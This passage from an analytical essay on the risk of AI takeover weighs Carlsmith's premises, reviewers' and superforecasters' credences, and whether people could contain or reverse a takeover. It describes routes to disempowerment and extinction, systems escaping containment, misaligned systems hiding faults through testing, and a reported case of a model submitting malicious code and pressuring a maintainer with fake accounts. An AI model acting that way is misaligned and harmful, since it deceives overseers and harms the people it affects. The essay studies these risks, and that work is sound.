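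Grace doubts the gradual branch on different grounds, arguing that people's power comes mostly from society and not from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would probably contribute a lot to one research project, but not outdo all of human science. This is a reason to doubt that a few mildly superhuman systems would be a threat, but it applies much less to a population of them the size of a country, or to the systems Soares has in mind.

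Bales and colleagues keep the argument about power-seeking separate from the singularity hypothesis, and give three reasons why AI might succeed in gaining power. It might be "supercapable", there might be many cooperating copies, or people might hand over power because the systems are useful. An intelligence explosion would help explain only how AI became supercapable. A critic who refutes the singularity hypothesis still has to address the other two reasons, and the possibility that ordinary research produces supercapable AI.

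### From superintelligence to the singularity hypothesis

A critic who agrees with Soares that disempowering humanity takes superintelligence might argue that superintelligence requires the kind of growth the singularity hypothesis describes, that such growth is improbable, and that a takeover is therefore improbable too. The conclusion follows, but the claim that superintelligence requires such growth is false if ordinary progress can also produce superintelligence.

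Bales and colleagues summarize David Chalmers's argument for the singularity hypothesis in three steps. There will be human-level AI before long, soon after that there will be AI that surpasses most people, and soon after that there will be AI far above the human level. Without either "soon after", the argument still ends in superintelligence, but superintelligence may take a century to arrive. Progress could be slow even if AI improves AI. Bales and colleagues mention that it might take years of trial and error for a 10% gain in intelligence to produce a 10% gain in the ability to design AI.

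Thorstad counts a doubling every two years as too slow for the singularity hypothesis, because a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. But if that gain began in 2026, it would be complete by 2046, well before Carlsmith's deadline of 2070. AI would then have improved about as much as the singularity hypothesis predicts, even though the hypothesis would be false.

Growth can also be too slow for either claim to hold. At 2% a year, capability would rise only about 2.4-fold between 2026 and 2070. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore relevant to whether superintelligence will arrive by a given date, and it matters more the earlier the date. It matters little to Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, which has no deadline. Evidence of a ceiling on capability would weaken that thesis more. Grace points out that some tasks leave little room to improve on people, either because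 people already do them nearly perfectly or because nobody could do them much better. For example, AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. If the skills that bring power were mostly like that, neither slow progress nor an explosion would lead to the abilities Soares describes.

### What a slower arrival costs the argument

Replacing an explosion with decades of ordinary progress leaves the final level of capability the same and changes almost everything around it.

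The leading system would probably have rivals. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith described a scenario in which one AI could kill everyone fairly easily, even while the rest of the world was improving its own AI and trying to defend itself. He asked how much less pessimistic Soares would be if take-off were slower or a decisive advantage harder to get. Soares gave no separate estimate. He thought it was close to settled that such advantages exist and that getting them takes deep thinking. But a design for a new weapon gives its owner a decisive advantage only if nobody else has the design or a defence against it, and with slow progress somebody else would often have one or the other.

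People would also have more time to learn. Adler stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares think people could solve alignment by trial and error, as they solved flight, if they could survive the errors. Carlsmith expects years of work with APS systems before anything more dangerous arrives, with developers trying systems out in limited settings and withdrawing them when something goes wrong. He worries that imagining "a big red deploy button" that someone presses once, with no idea what will happen, is misleading. His earlier point that misaligned systems might hide their faults still applies, so people may learn less from the extra years than they hope.

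The defenders would have better tools as well. Grace calls human-level capability a moving target, since AI should be compared with people who have the latest AI. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. An agent would still have some advantages over a person with a tool, such as keeping the final goal in mind at every stage of a task. These advantages may be small on a large, important project, where people can take the time to use their tools properly.

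For these reasons, the level of capability needed for a takeover isn't fixed. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier says it makes no sense to name an IQ at which a system can conquer the world, because its success also depends on what everyone else does. A system that could have defeated the governments of 2026 might lose to those of 2060. So an argument without an intelligence explosion may have to assume a more capable system, unless people have meanwhile become so dependent on AI that they are easier to defeat.

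### Capability at the end of 2026

AI is now somewhere between the two thresholds, and has probably passed the lower one. Persuasion is one of the tasks on Carlsmith's list for APS systems. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In research, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

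Current systems can also make plans that take account of people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This makes Carlsmith's estimate of a 65% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 look low, though it doesn't show that the model understood the benefits of long-term power as well as a person would, which strategic awareness requires.

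AI isn't superintelligent yet, since none of the six models in Epoch AI's November test met even the standard for an employee. How soon that changes depends heavily on whether AI is speeding up AI research, and the leading laboratories have given conflicting accounts of whether it is.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed its latest model's unusually high score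 to more computing power and investment. But the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

The Anthropic and October DeepMind reports conflict less than they seem to, because one measures a share of the work and the other a rate of progress. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would take 74% as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. AI could also be contributing even if the rate of progress is steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Thorstad argues, progress might have slowed without AI's help. Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with the October report, though he meant AI helping to build its successors, which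 is a looser idea than one system repeatedly improving itself.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) expects much faster change. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so anyone who thinks DeepMind's October report is more typical should expect a later date.

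These developments weaken any critique that depends on AI improving slowly. It is no longer reasonable to assume that systems that outperform experts at most intellectual work are decades of research away. But these developments don't establish the accelerating growth that the singularity hypothesis predicts, and a steadily rising capability index is, if anything, what Thorstad would expect.

Nor do they show that systems short of superintelligence could disempower humanity. If the AI Futures Project is right, a person could reasonably give Carlsmith's premise 5 a high credence because superintelligence will probably be here within a few years. That credence would depend on superintelligence just as much as if superintelligence were a century away. If progress stopped at the present level instead, Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis would not apply to any existing system, and premise 5 would have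 to rely on what very large numbers of systems like today's could do.

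## How much the risk estimate depends on far-superhuman systems

Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 averages over worlds in which AI stays close to the level of human experts and worlds in which it goes far beyond them, and Carlsmith doesn't give a separate estimate for each. A critic could argue that the case relies on superintelligence because most of the estimated risk would disappear without far-superhuman systems. Whether that is true depends mainly on how likely weaker systems are to disempower humanity.

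### Splitting the 40%

Three probabilities determine the credence in premise 5. Each assumes that premises 1 to 4 hold.

- s is the chance that far-superhuman systems exist by 2070.
- a is the chance that AI disempowers humanity if they exist.
- b is the chance that AI disempowers humanity if they don't.

The credence in premise 5 is then sa + (1 − s)b.

Suppose a is 80%. Someone who thinks weaker systems would nearly always lose might set b at 5%. To reach Carlsmith's 40%, they need 0.40 = 0.80s + 0.05(1 − s), which makes s about 47%. Far-superhuman systems then account for 37 of the 40 percentage points, or about 93% of the total. If b is 30%, s only needs to be 20%, and far-superhuman systems account for 16 of the 40 points, or 40% of the total.

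Carlsmith's other five premises multiply to about 12.8%. If s were zero, the credence in premise 5 would equal b, and the total risk would fall from about 5% to about 0.6% (with b at 5%) or 3.9% (with b at 30%). Other values of b work the same way, with a still at 80%:

| b | s needed to get 40% | Share of the 40% from far-superhuman systems | Total risk if s were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
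| 5% | 47% | 93% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 43% | 86% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 20% | 40% | 3.9% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |

These inputs are only illustrative, and the 80% for a is as much a guess as the rest, but it has little effect on the results. Raising a to 95% lowers the share from 93% to 92% when b is 5%, and from 40% to 37% when b is 30%. The last column doesn't change, because it is 12.8% multiplied by b. Anyone who accepts the 40% therefore needs only b to work out how much risk would remain.

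Without far-superhuman systems, the risk would fall by less than their share of the credence. With b at 30%, they account for 40% of the credence, but removing them lowers the total by only about a quarter, from 5.1% to 3.9%, because AI would still disempower humanity in 30% of the worlds with such systems if its abilities stayed lower.

The split also depends on how "far superhuman" is defined, especially for huge populations of systems like the one Karnofsky describes. Far-superhuman systems are absent from 80 worlds in every 100, and with b at 30%, AI disempowers humanity in 24 of those 80. Suppose that 16 of the 80 contain a population of near-human systems that cooperates well enough to far outperform any government, and that this population disempowers humanity in 80% of those 16 worlds. Counting such populations as far superhuman raises s from 20% to 36% and the share from 40% to 72%,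 and lowers b to 17.5%, without changing the total risk.

### The scenarios Carlsmith considers most likely

Carlsmith's replies to reviewers give some idea of how he might split the 40%. Garfinkel wrote in his review that he wasn't sure how to picture disempowerment. AI systems might remove human power piece by piece, one "unit" a year, or a particular disaster might remove it all at once. Carlsmith answered that he put the most weight on two possibilities:

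- Some of the AI systems get nearly all the power through something like a decisive strategic advantage.
- Misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways during a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years, without a coordinated rebellion.

He was more optimistic about slower versions of the piecemeal scenario, because people might notice what was happening and coordinate to prevent it.

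A decisive advantage is easiest to imagine for far-superhuman systems, though a weaker system might also gain one if its opponents were careless or dependent on it. The five-year scenario specifies speed, not how capable the systems are. In his replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith also said he expected complicated bargaining between people and "not-yet-crazy-powerful misaligned AIs" if take-off was slower and many systems competed. He called this a source of comfort.

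All of this suggests that Carlsmith's b is below 40% and his a is above 40%, but it doesn't show whether b is closer to 5% or to 30%. The risk without far-superhuman systems could therefore be anywhere from about 1 in 160 to 1 in 26.

### What else would change without far-superhuman systems

Setting s to zero while leaving the other five premises alone assumes that the change wouldn't affect them, which is probably false. High capability makes disempowerment easier, but it may also make alignment harder, which is the subject of premise 3.

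Garfinkel gave the example of a couch potato, who makes plans and understands what power is for but mostly stays at home playing video games. Carlsmith agreed that AI systems like this were worth keeping in mind. But he thought the relevant question was whether developers could build a system that was equally unthreatening even though it greatly outperformed people at science, strategy and hacking, and so could pursue its objectives far more ably. If developers never had to align anything that capable, a credence of 40% in premise 3 might be too high. Lowering that credence to 30% would reduce the total risk estimate from 3.9% to 2.9% when b is 30%.

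Evidence that far-superhuman systems won't exist by 2070 would also suggest that AI progress is slower than expected, which makes APS systems less likely too. Suppose far-superhuman systems arrive in 47% of the worlds where premises 1 to 4 hold and in 20% of all other worlds. Learning that they won't arrive then lowers the chance that premises 1 to 4 hold from 13.5% to 9.4%. With b at 5%, the total risk is about 0.45%, instead of the 0.6% from changing premise 5 alone.

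Progress since 2021 raises the estimate. If APS systems are now almost certain to be feasible by 2070, replacing Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 with 100% raises the product of the other premises from 12.8% to 19.8%. The total without far-superhuman systems would then be about 1% with b at 5% and 5.9% with b at 30%. The higher figure exceeds Carlsmith's original estimate, which included far-superhuman systems. This calculation assumes that the earlier arrival of APS systems wouldn't affect the other premises, which is doubtful, since people would have less time to solve alignment but more time before 2070 to respond to failures.

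The same calculation helps interpret Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10%. If only premise 5 had changed, it would have to be about 78% to give a total of 10%. If premise 1 were also raised to 100%, premise 5 would need to rise only to about 51%. So the higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that Carlsmith became much more confident that misaligned systems would win.

### What the reviewers thought

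Open Philanthropy collected reviews of Carlsmith's draft and published twelve of them. Eleven reviewers gave a separate credence for premise 5:

- Thorstad, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel
- the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace
- the AI researcher Neel Nanda
- Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both went on to write *AI 2027*
- an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and an anonymous academic computer scientist

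Soares, the twelfth reviewer, used fewer premises. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 with each reviewer's figure, while keeping his other five credences, shows how much that premise matters by itself. The table also gives each reviewer's credence that premises 4 and 5 are both true, assuming premises 1 to 3.

| Reviewer | Premise 5 | Carlsmith's total with that figure | Premises 4 and 5 together | Reviewer's own total |
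|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous computer scientist | Far below 1% | Far below 0.13% | Far below 1% | Below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 2.6% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 3.9% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 5.1% | 26% | 5% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 6.4% | 40% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 6.4% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 64% | 8.2% | 40% | 9% |
| Wallace | 75% | 9.6% | 71% | 2% |
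| Lifland | 80% | 10.3% | 72% | 30% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 11.6% | 9% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 12.2% | 86% | 65% |

Changing the probability of premise 5 can lower Carlsmith's total much more than it can raise it. Thorstad's figure would divide the total by 80, while certainty of disempowerment would multiply it by only 2.5. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% must therefore come mostly from greater pessimism about the earlier premises.

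Seven of the eleven reviewers gave premise 5 a higher credence than Carlsmith did, and the median was 50%. Yet seven of the eleven also gave a lower overall risk estimate than he did. Most of the reviewers who put the total risk below 5% did so partly because of earlier premises, and for three of them premise 5 was a reason for a higher estimate.

Wallace, one of the three, gave premise 5 a credence of 75% but put only a 10% chance on APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, which kept his total at about 2%. AI progress since his forecast has made that 10% look much too low. With Carlsmith's 65% instead, and no deduction for premise 6, which Wallace didn't estimate, his figures would give about 11%.

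The anonymous engineer also arrived at 2%, but with different reasoning. They were optimistic about warning shots and gave only a 10% chance that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, given premises 1 to 3. If that damage happened, they thought disempowerment was 90% likely. The two figures are consistent because damage on that scale would be evidence that people were failing to cope.

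Thorstad's total of 0.00002% depends even more on alignment than on disempowerment. He gave premise 3, on alignment, a credence of 0.1%, against Carlsmith's 40%, which makes his total 400 times smaller. His 0.5% for premise 5, on disempowerment, makes it another 80 times smaller. With Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment and everything else unchanged, his total would still be only about 0.002%. The 0.00002% is therefore not a measure of how hard he thinks it is for weaker systems to take over.

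Garfinkel found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately. A trillion dollars of damage might come from a financial crash, a laboratory leak, a war or a bad policy that slowed economic growth, and these would be very different evidence about what would happen next. He would have preferred to skip premise 4 and estimate permanent disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without causing any "damage", by building their own successful economy and expanding into space.

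When the two premises are combined, as Garfinkel suggests, the median reviewer gives 20%, below Carlsmith's 26%, although the median for premise 5 alone is above his. The anonymous engineer's estimate drops from second highest to third lowest. The combined figure better measures how far reviewers trust people to stop misaligned systems, because it counts successes both before and after the trillion dollars of damage.

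### Whether take-off explains the differences

Only two of the twelve reviewers, Aschenbrenner and Soares, raised take-off among their main objections. Aschenbrenner expected correction to be fairly easy without foom or a long, correlated deception, but wrote that "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could suddenly build advanced APS systems in a world like the present one.

His 20% might therefore combine a very high a with a very low b. If a was 95% and b was 5%, s would be about 17%, and far-superhuman systems would supply 79% of his credence. He didn't give these figures, and they rest on the assumption that such systems would arrive through a sudden explosion. Deception may not require a sudden explosion, but he thought it would require extremely advanced long-range planning, since the systems would have to appear harmless through years of testing and use. In both cases, he seems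 to have had in mind systems much more capable than one that only just meets the APS standard.

The other reviewers' reasons had less to do with the speed of progress. Kokotajlo expected people to respond badly, and saw many ways that suitable warning shots might never come. Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, to people handing over power voluntarily, and to human advantages other than intelligence. Tarsney thought that if AI systems did disempower people, it might turn out that people should have given them power in the first place. These considerations could raise or lower b even if we don't assume an intelligence explosion.

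We can't tell from the credences alone what the reviewers thought about far-superhuman systems, because different combinations of s, a and b can produce the same credence. If a is 80% and b is 5%, an s of 20% gives Aschenbrenner's 20% and an s of 100% gives Lifland's 80%. The two would then agree about what AI could do at each level and disagree only about which level it would reach. But the same two credences could also come from people who agree about s and disagree about how easily weaker systems could win. Evidence about the pace of AI progress would help resolve the first disagreement but would barely help with the second.

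### The superforecasters' lower figures

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters to estimate the same premises. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. They worked alone at first, then discussed the questions and challenged one another's views. These are the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
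|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficult | 40% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether systems with bad objectives would become available to deploy, but far more confident that people would cope with them. They gave premises 4 and 5 together a credence of about 1.3%, against Carlsmith's 26%. Replacing Carlsmith's figure for premise 5 with their 5% lowers his product to about 0.6%, the same as the earlier calculation with s at zero and b at 5%. But their 5% covers all levels of AI capability, including whatever chance they gave to far-superhuman systems, so their b was probably lower still.

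In answer to additional questions, they put a 40% chance on AGI by 2070, which gives some indication of how much capability they expected. This is half their figure for APS systems, which have to meet a lower standard. If every far-superhuman system would also be an AGI, these forecasts imply that such systems could exist by 2070 in at most about half of the worlds where APS systems are feasible. After the progress of the past three years, 40% looks much too low. This is a reason to think their estimate of disempowerment was also too low, to the extent that it depended on AI staying limited.

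Carlsmith said in October 2023 that he hadn't moved his views heavily towards the superforecasters'. Most of their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. Still, the results made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, as they should have, since he would presumably have become more confident if the superforecasters had agreed with him.

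Carlsmith was least inclined to defer to the superforecasters on premise 6, which he regarded as substantially a matter of ethics. Someone could agree with them about what AI will do and still think it would be a catastrophe for humanity to lose power permanently. Replacing only their 40% for premise 6 with his 95% would more than double the product of their figures.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

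Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about 0.2%, lower than the 1% they gave for the overall risk. The two figures don't have to match, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the next. But the gap is also consistent with the multiple-stage fallacy, which Yudkowsky and others have warned about. In this fallacy, someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a low total that reflects the splitting more than the evidence.

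Part of the problem is a reluctance to use very high probabilities. A person who never goes above 90% can't get a total above 73% with three premises, or above 53% with six. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for a three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. He then said these numbers still seemed a bit too low, probably because he hadn't allowed properly for the fallacy. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Part of that gap could come from disasters that don't fit all six premises.

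People may also fail to take in what the earlier premises would have taught them. Imagine that half of all possible worlds where premises 1 to 3 hold have competent governments and developers, and half don't:

- In the competent worlds, misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage 30% of the time, and go on to disempower humanity in 10% of those cases.
- In the incompetent worlds, they do the damage 90% of the time, and go on to disempower humanity in 50% of those cases.

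Once the damage has happened, the chance of being in an incompetent world rises from 50% to 75%, because incompetent worlds account for 45 of the 60 cases of damage in every 100 worlds. The right credence in premise 5 is therefore 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%. A forecaster who forgot to update would weight the 10% and 50% equally and get 30%.

The probability of far-superhuman systems, s, must also be conditional on a trillion dollars of damage having happened. If such systems make that damage more likely, then the damage is evidence that they exist, so s may be well above a person's ordinary forecast for them. Someone who uses the ordinary forecast will then underestimate both the probability of premise 5 and how much far-superhuman systems contribute to it.

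Neither leaving the argument whole nor reversing it solves the problem. In the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith agreed that the fallacy was a concern but replied that an undivided claim can hide how many separate things have to be true. Soares and Lifland both thought it might be more natural to ask what has to go right for humanity to reach safety, but the same reluctance to use high probabilities would then exaggerate the danger. If six things have to go right and a cautious person gives each of them 90%, the chance of disaster comes out at 47%.

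Carlsmith also included versions of his argument in positive terms, which start from the ways people might avoid catastrophe. These versions negate the original premises, and he made their numbers agree with the originals. They can correct for the pessimistic wording, but they aren't an independent estimate of what safety requires.

### Why one person's credence may not fit another's argument

Correlated premises make the reviewers' table less reliable than it looks. Each credence for premise 5 assumes that the earlier premises hold, but each reviewer imagines them coming true in a different way. Kokotajlo's 95% applies to the worlds he expected, in which APS systems arrive by about 2030 with little useful warning. Substituting it into Carlsmith's product gives a total of 12%, which neither of them may accept, because it combines Kokotajlo's view of a world with little time to prepare and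 Carlsmith's view of one with much more.

Aschenbrenner gave APS systems only a 25% chance of being feasible by 2070. Raising that to 100% and keeping his other figures would increase his total risk estimate from 0.5% to 2.1%. But he expected very capable AI of other kinds to come well before APS systems, and said this order affected how difficult alignment and correction would be. People would have had years of experience and better tools by the time the dangerous systems arrived. Now that the systems have come sooner than he expected, we can't simply keep his 20% for premise 5.

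The reviewers also meant different things by disempowerment. Aschenbrenner counted mainly the catastrophic kind in his 20%, and said he would have given premise 6 less than 50% if he had included subtler kinds. Garfinkel wondered about an AI dictator that cared about human welfare but would never give up power. Carlsmith replied that this wasn't the relevant kind of disempowerment if people could still direct large amounts of resources as they wished. Someone who counts such a dictator as disempowerment will tend to have a higher credence in premise 5 and a lower one in premise 6, so the two numbers should be interpreted together.

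### What a dozen reviewers can show

Open Philanthropy chose its reviewers for what they could contribute, not to represent experts in general. They include people who work on AI risk and people who have published arguments against it. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format. Carlsmith warns that his friends and colleagues are "heavily selected" for being worried about these issues, and he expects this to distort his judgement. An average of the reviewers' credences would mostly reflect whom Open Philanthropy chose to ask. The superforecasters read the same report, and their median for premise 5 was a tenth of the reviewers'.

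A small group can still refute a general claim if it includes a counterexample. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both think disempowerment would be very likely after a trillion dollars of damage, but they think the overall risk is small. Estimates ranged from below 1% to 95%, so Carlsmith's section on correction didn't bring careful readers close to agreement, whatever their views on superintelligence.

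To find b, researchers would have to ask reviewers how likely people are to lose power for good if premises 1 to 4 are true but no AI system or group of systems ever far outperforms the best human organisations. None of the forms included this question.

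## Whether people could contain a takeover attempt or recover from it

Carlsmith's premise 5 is true only if AI systems take power from almost all of humanity and keep it permanently. It would be false if people stopped the attempt or reversed the takeover later. If AI systems won a war against humanity and lost control fifty years later, that would be a disaster, but the disempowerment wouldn't have been permanent.

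### Three senses of disempowerment

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), points out that most discussion of takeover tries to show that AI could gain vast power, and neglects whether people would lose power as a result. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, but the people whose health improves can also do more. Carlsmith defines power as something that helps with almost any goal. This is an ability to do things, which one person can gain without anyone else losing it. An argument that powerful AI would disempower people therefore has to explain how the AI would get or use its power at their expense.

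Bales distinguishes three ways in which people might end up disempowered:

- **Domination.** AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent and the coach uses it for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation.** People lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships.
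- **Disenfranchisement.** Humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales mostly leaves open how bad each of these would be. Bales (2025) later repeats the philosopher Toby Ord's examples of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can't recover, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Permanent incapacitation of nearly everyone would clearly be as bad as these examples. Domination would be as bad if it were cruel and lasting, but an AI that controlled people mainly by paying them well might leave most lives much as they are.

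Disenfranchisement is harder to judge. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People could have excellent lives but no say in almost everything that happened from then on. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends largely on what the AI civilisation is like and how much one values the future people might have had elsewhere in the galaxy.

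The three also differ in how capable AI would have to be. Bales suggests that AI systems might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Very weak systems couldn't get that power, and very strong ones would have less reason to want it, because they would have little use for human workers and little to fear from human anger. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure that it exists.

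Even inside that zone, force might be a bad choice for an AI. Countries often trade for what they could try to seize, because war is expensive and they might lose. People would probably retaliate against an AI that attacked them, and could ally with other AI systems.

A system above the zone could still incapacitate people without trying to control them, by taking the land and energy they need. It would do this only if it had what Bales calls a broadly scoped goal, one that covers long periods and large scales and is always better served by having more resources. A system whose goal was to give good advice about one share purchase in the next minute would have no reason to take that land and energy.

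Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require "extremely strong forms of AI empowerment", and that the case for expecting these is speculative. This supports Thorstad's complaint that Carlsmith's argument is incomplete. It gives less support to Thorstad's credence of 0.5%, because Bales leans towards scepticism about takeover but regards the matter as unsettled.

### From damage to control that nobody can reverse

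A system can do great damage without being able to keep anything it gains. Taking and keeping control of a country's armed forces, power supply and communications is much harder, because the people who used to run them will try to get them back. A system that people had already put in charge of these institutions would have a large head start.

Permanent control is harder still, since it has to survive every later attempt to end it. If people had a 1% chance each year of regaining power, AI would have about a 37% chance of staying in control for a century and a 0.004% chance for a thousand years. For AI to have a 95% chance of keeping control for a thousand years, people's annual chance would have to be about 1 in 20,000.

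However, that chance might fall over time, because AI could improve after the takeover, factories could stop needing human workers, and people could forget how to run things. If people's chance of regaining power started at 2% a year and halved every ten years, AI would have about a 74% chance of keeping control forever. Most of its risk of losing control would come in the first few decades.

The systems that take power therefore don't need to be able to hold it permanently themselves. A large group of systems near human level might take control, keep it for thirty years, and use that time to develop far-superhuman systems. Showing that AI would be only slightly superhuman on the day of a takeover therefore doesn't show that people could reverse it later. But this argument for existential risk still depends on far-superhuman systems being developed after the takeover.

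If AI never got far beyond human level, it would need something other than superior intelligence to make its rule permanent. Unlike human dictators, software doesn't grow old and die. But it needs working computers, electricity and replacement parts, so it would depend on either a highly automated economy or a lot of obedient people.

### What extinction would require

Extinction is the only outcome that is certainly permanent. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarised the study in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

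A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse of society with survivors as extinction.

The team examined three threats that people commonly consider existential:

- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors, even if AI could launch every warhead in the world.
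- **Pandemics** could plausibly cause extinction, but AI would somehow have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.
- **Climate change** of the ordinary kind would leave some habitable places. Much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale without international monitors finding out.

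In all these cases, the team concluded that AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on without people. Vermeer writes that extinction would be very hard but not impossible for AI to cause, and that developers could plausibly create a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

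None of the four is superintelligence, although superintelligence would help with all of them except the choice of objective. A system's ability to keep operating without people depends at least as much on robots and automated power stations as on its intelligence.

The study is good evidence that a moderately capable system couldn't quickly kill everyone by any of these three means. It is weaker evidence about systems that might invent a fourth, and it has little bearing on human disempowerment. An AI seeking control wouldn't need to kill everyone, and it wouldn't need to manage without people if it could make them work for it.

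Depending on human workers is risky for an AI, because the people who run power stations can also switch them off. Such an AI would have a strong reason not to destroy civilisation, because it would destroy itself too. If it did so anyway, the survivors could rebuild without anyone trying to stop them. Recovery would be much harder if the AI could maintain itself, because it could keep working against the survivors.

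### Barriers between harm and extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 paper by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, describes a series of barriers between harm and extinction. Developers might fail to align a system, testing might fail to reveal the problem, and the system might escape containment. Governments might fail to regulate it, people might fail to intervene once it does harm, and they might then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need to recover.

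The Sienickis argue that each step needs its own evidence. If a model breaks into a company's computers, for instance, it has got past the early barriers, but the break-in is almost no evidence about whether people could recover. They don't estimate the probability of extinction, and they warn against treating the argument as a single multiplication of probabilities, because different routes to disaster involve different barriers.

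Gradual disempowerment may happen without a disaster that alerts people to it. The paper suggests that people could still recover if, for example, they kept the legal right to overrule AI decisions and had an alternative to the AI. The right to overrule an AI that runs the electricity grid is of little use if nobody else can run the grid.

The paper also defines a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and people's ability to monitor, restrain and stop them. There is no agreed way to measure either. A growing gap isn't necessarily dangerous if the safeguards have plenty of margin, and keeping the gap constant doesn't guarantee safety. Systems with limited abilities can also be hard to control if people use them very widely or connect them to important decisions.

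On this account, losing control of AI doesn't require a system better than people at everything. Loss of control would lead to extinction only if every remaining barrier on some route to extinction also failed. These failures may not be independent, since people would need the same governments and communication networks to intervene and to recover.

### The chances people would have to intervene

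Some critics of AI risk think people would have so many chances to stop a dangerous AI that they would surely take one. The psychologist Steven Pinker says people can avoid the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful computer by not building one. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a computer trying to destroy them and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, though mainly from people misusing it.

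*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the checkpoints argument, which holds that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the whole economy, allowed it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failed to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these points.

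The same commercial or military competition could lead people to miss all five chances to prevent a catastrophe, so the chances may not be independent. If they were independent and each had a 50% probability of working, at least one would work 97% of the time. The argument also shows only that people could prevent a catastrophe, while premise 5 depends on whether they would.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that any checkpoint after the creation of a superintelligence is unpromising, because critics underestimate what such a system could do. They list several abilities it would have. Some of these don't depend much on superintelligence:

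| Ability | Would a system near human level have it? |
|---|---|
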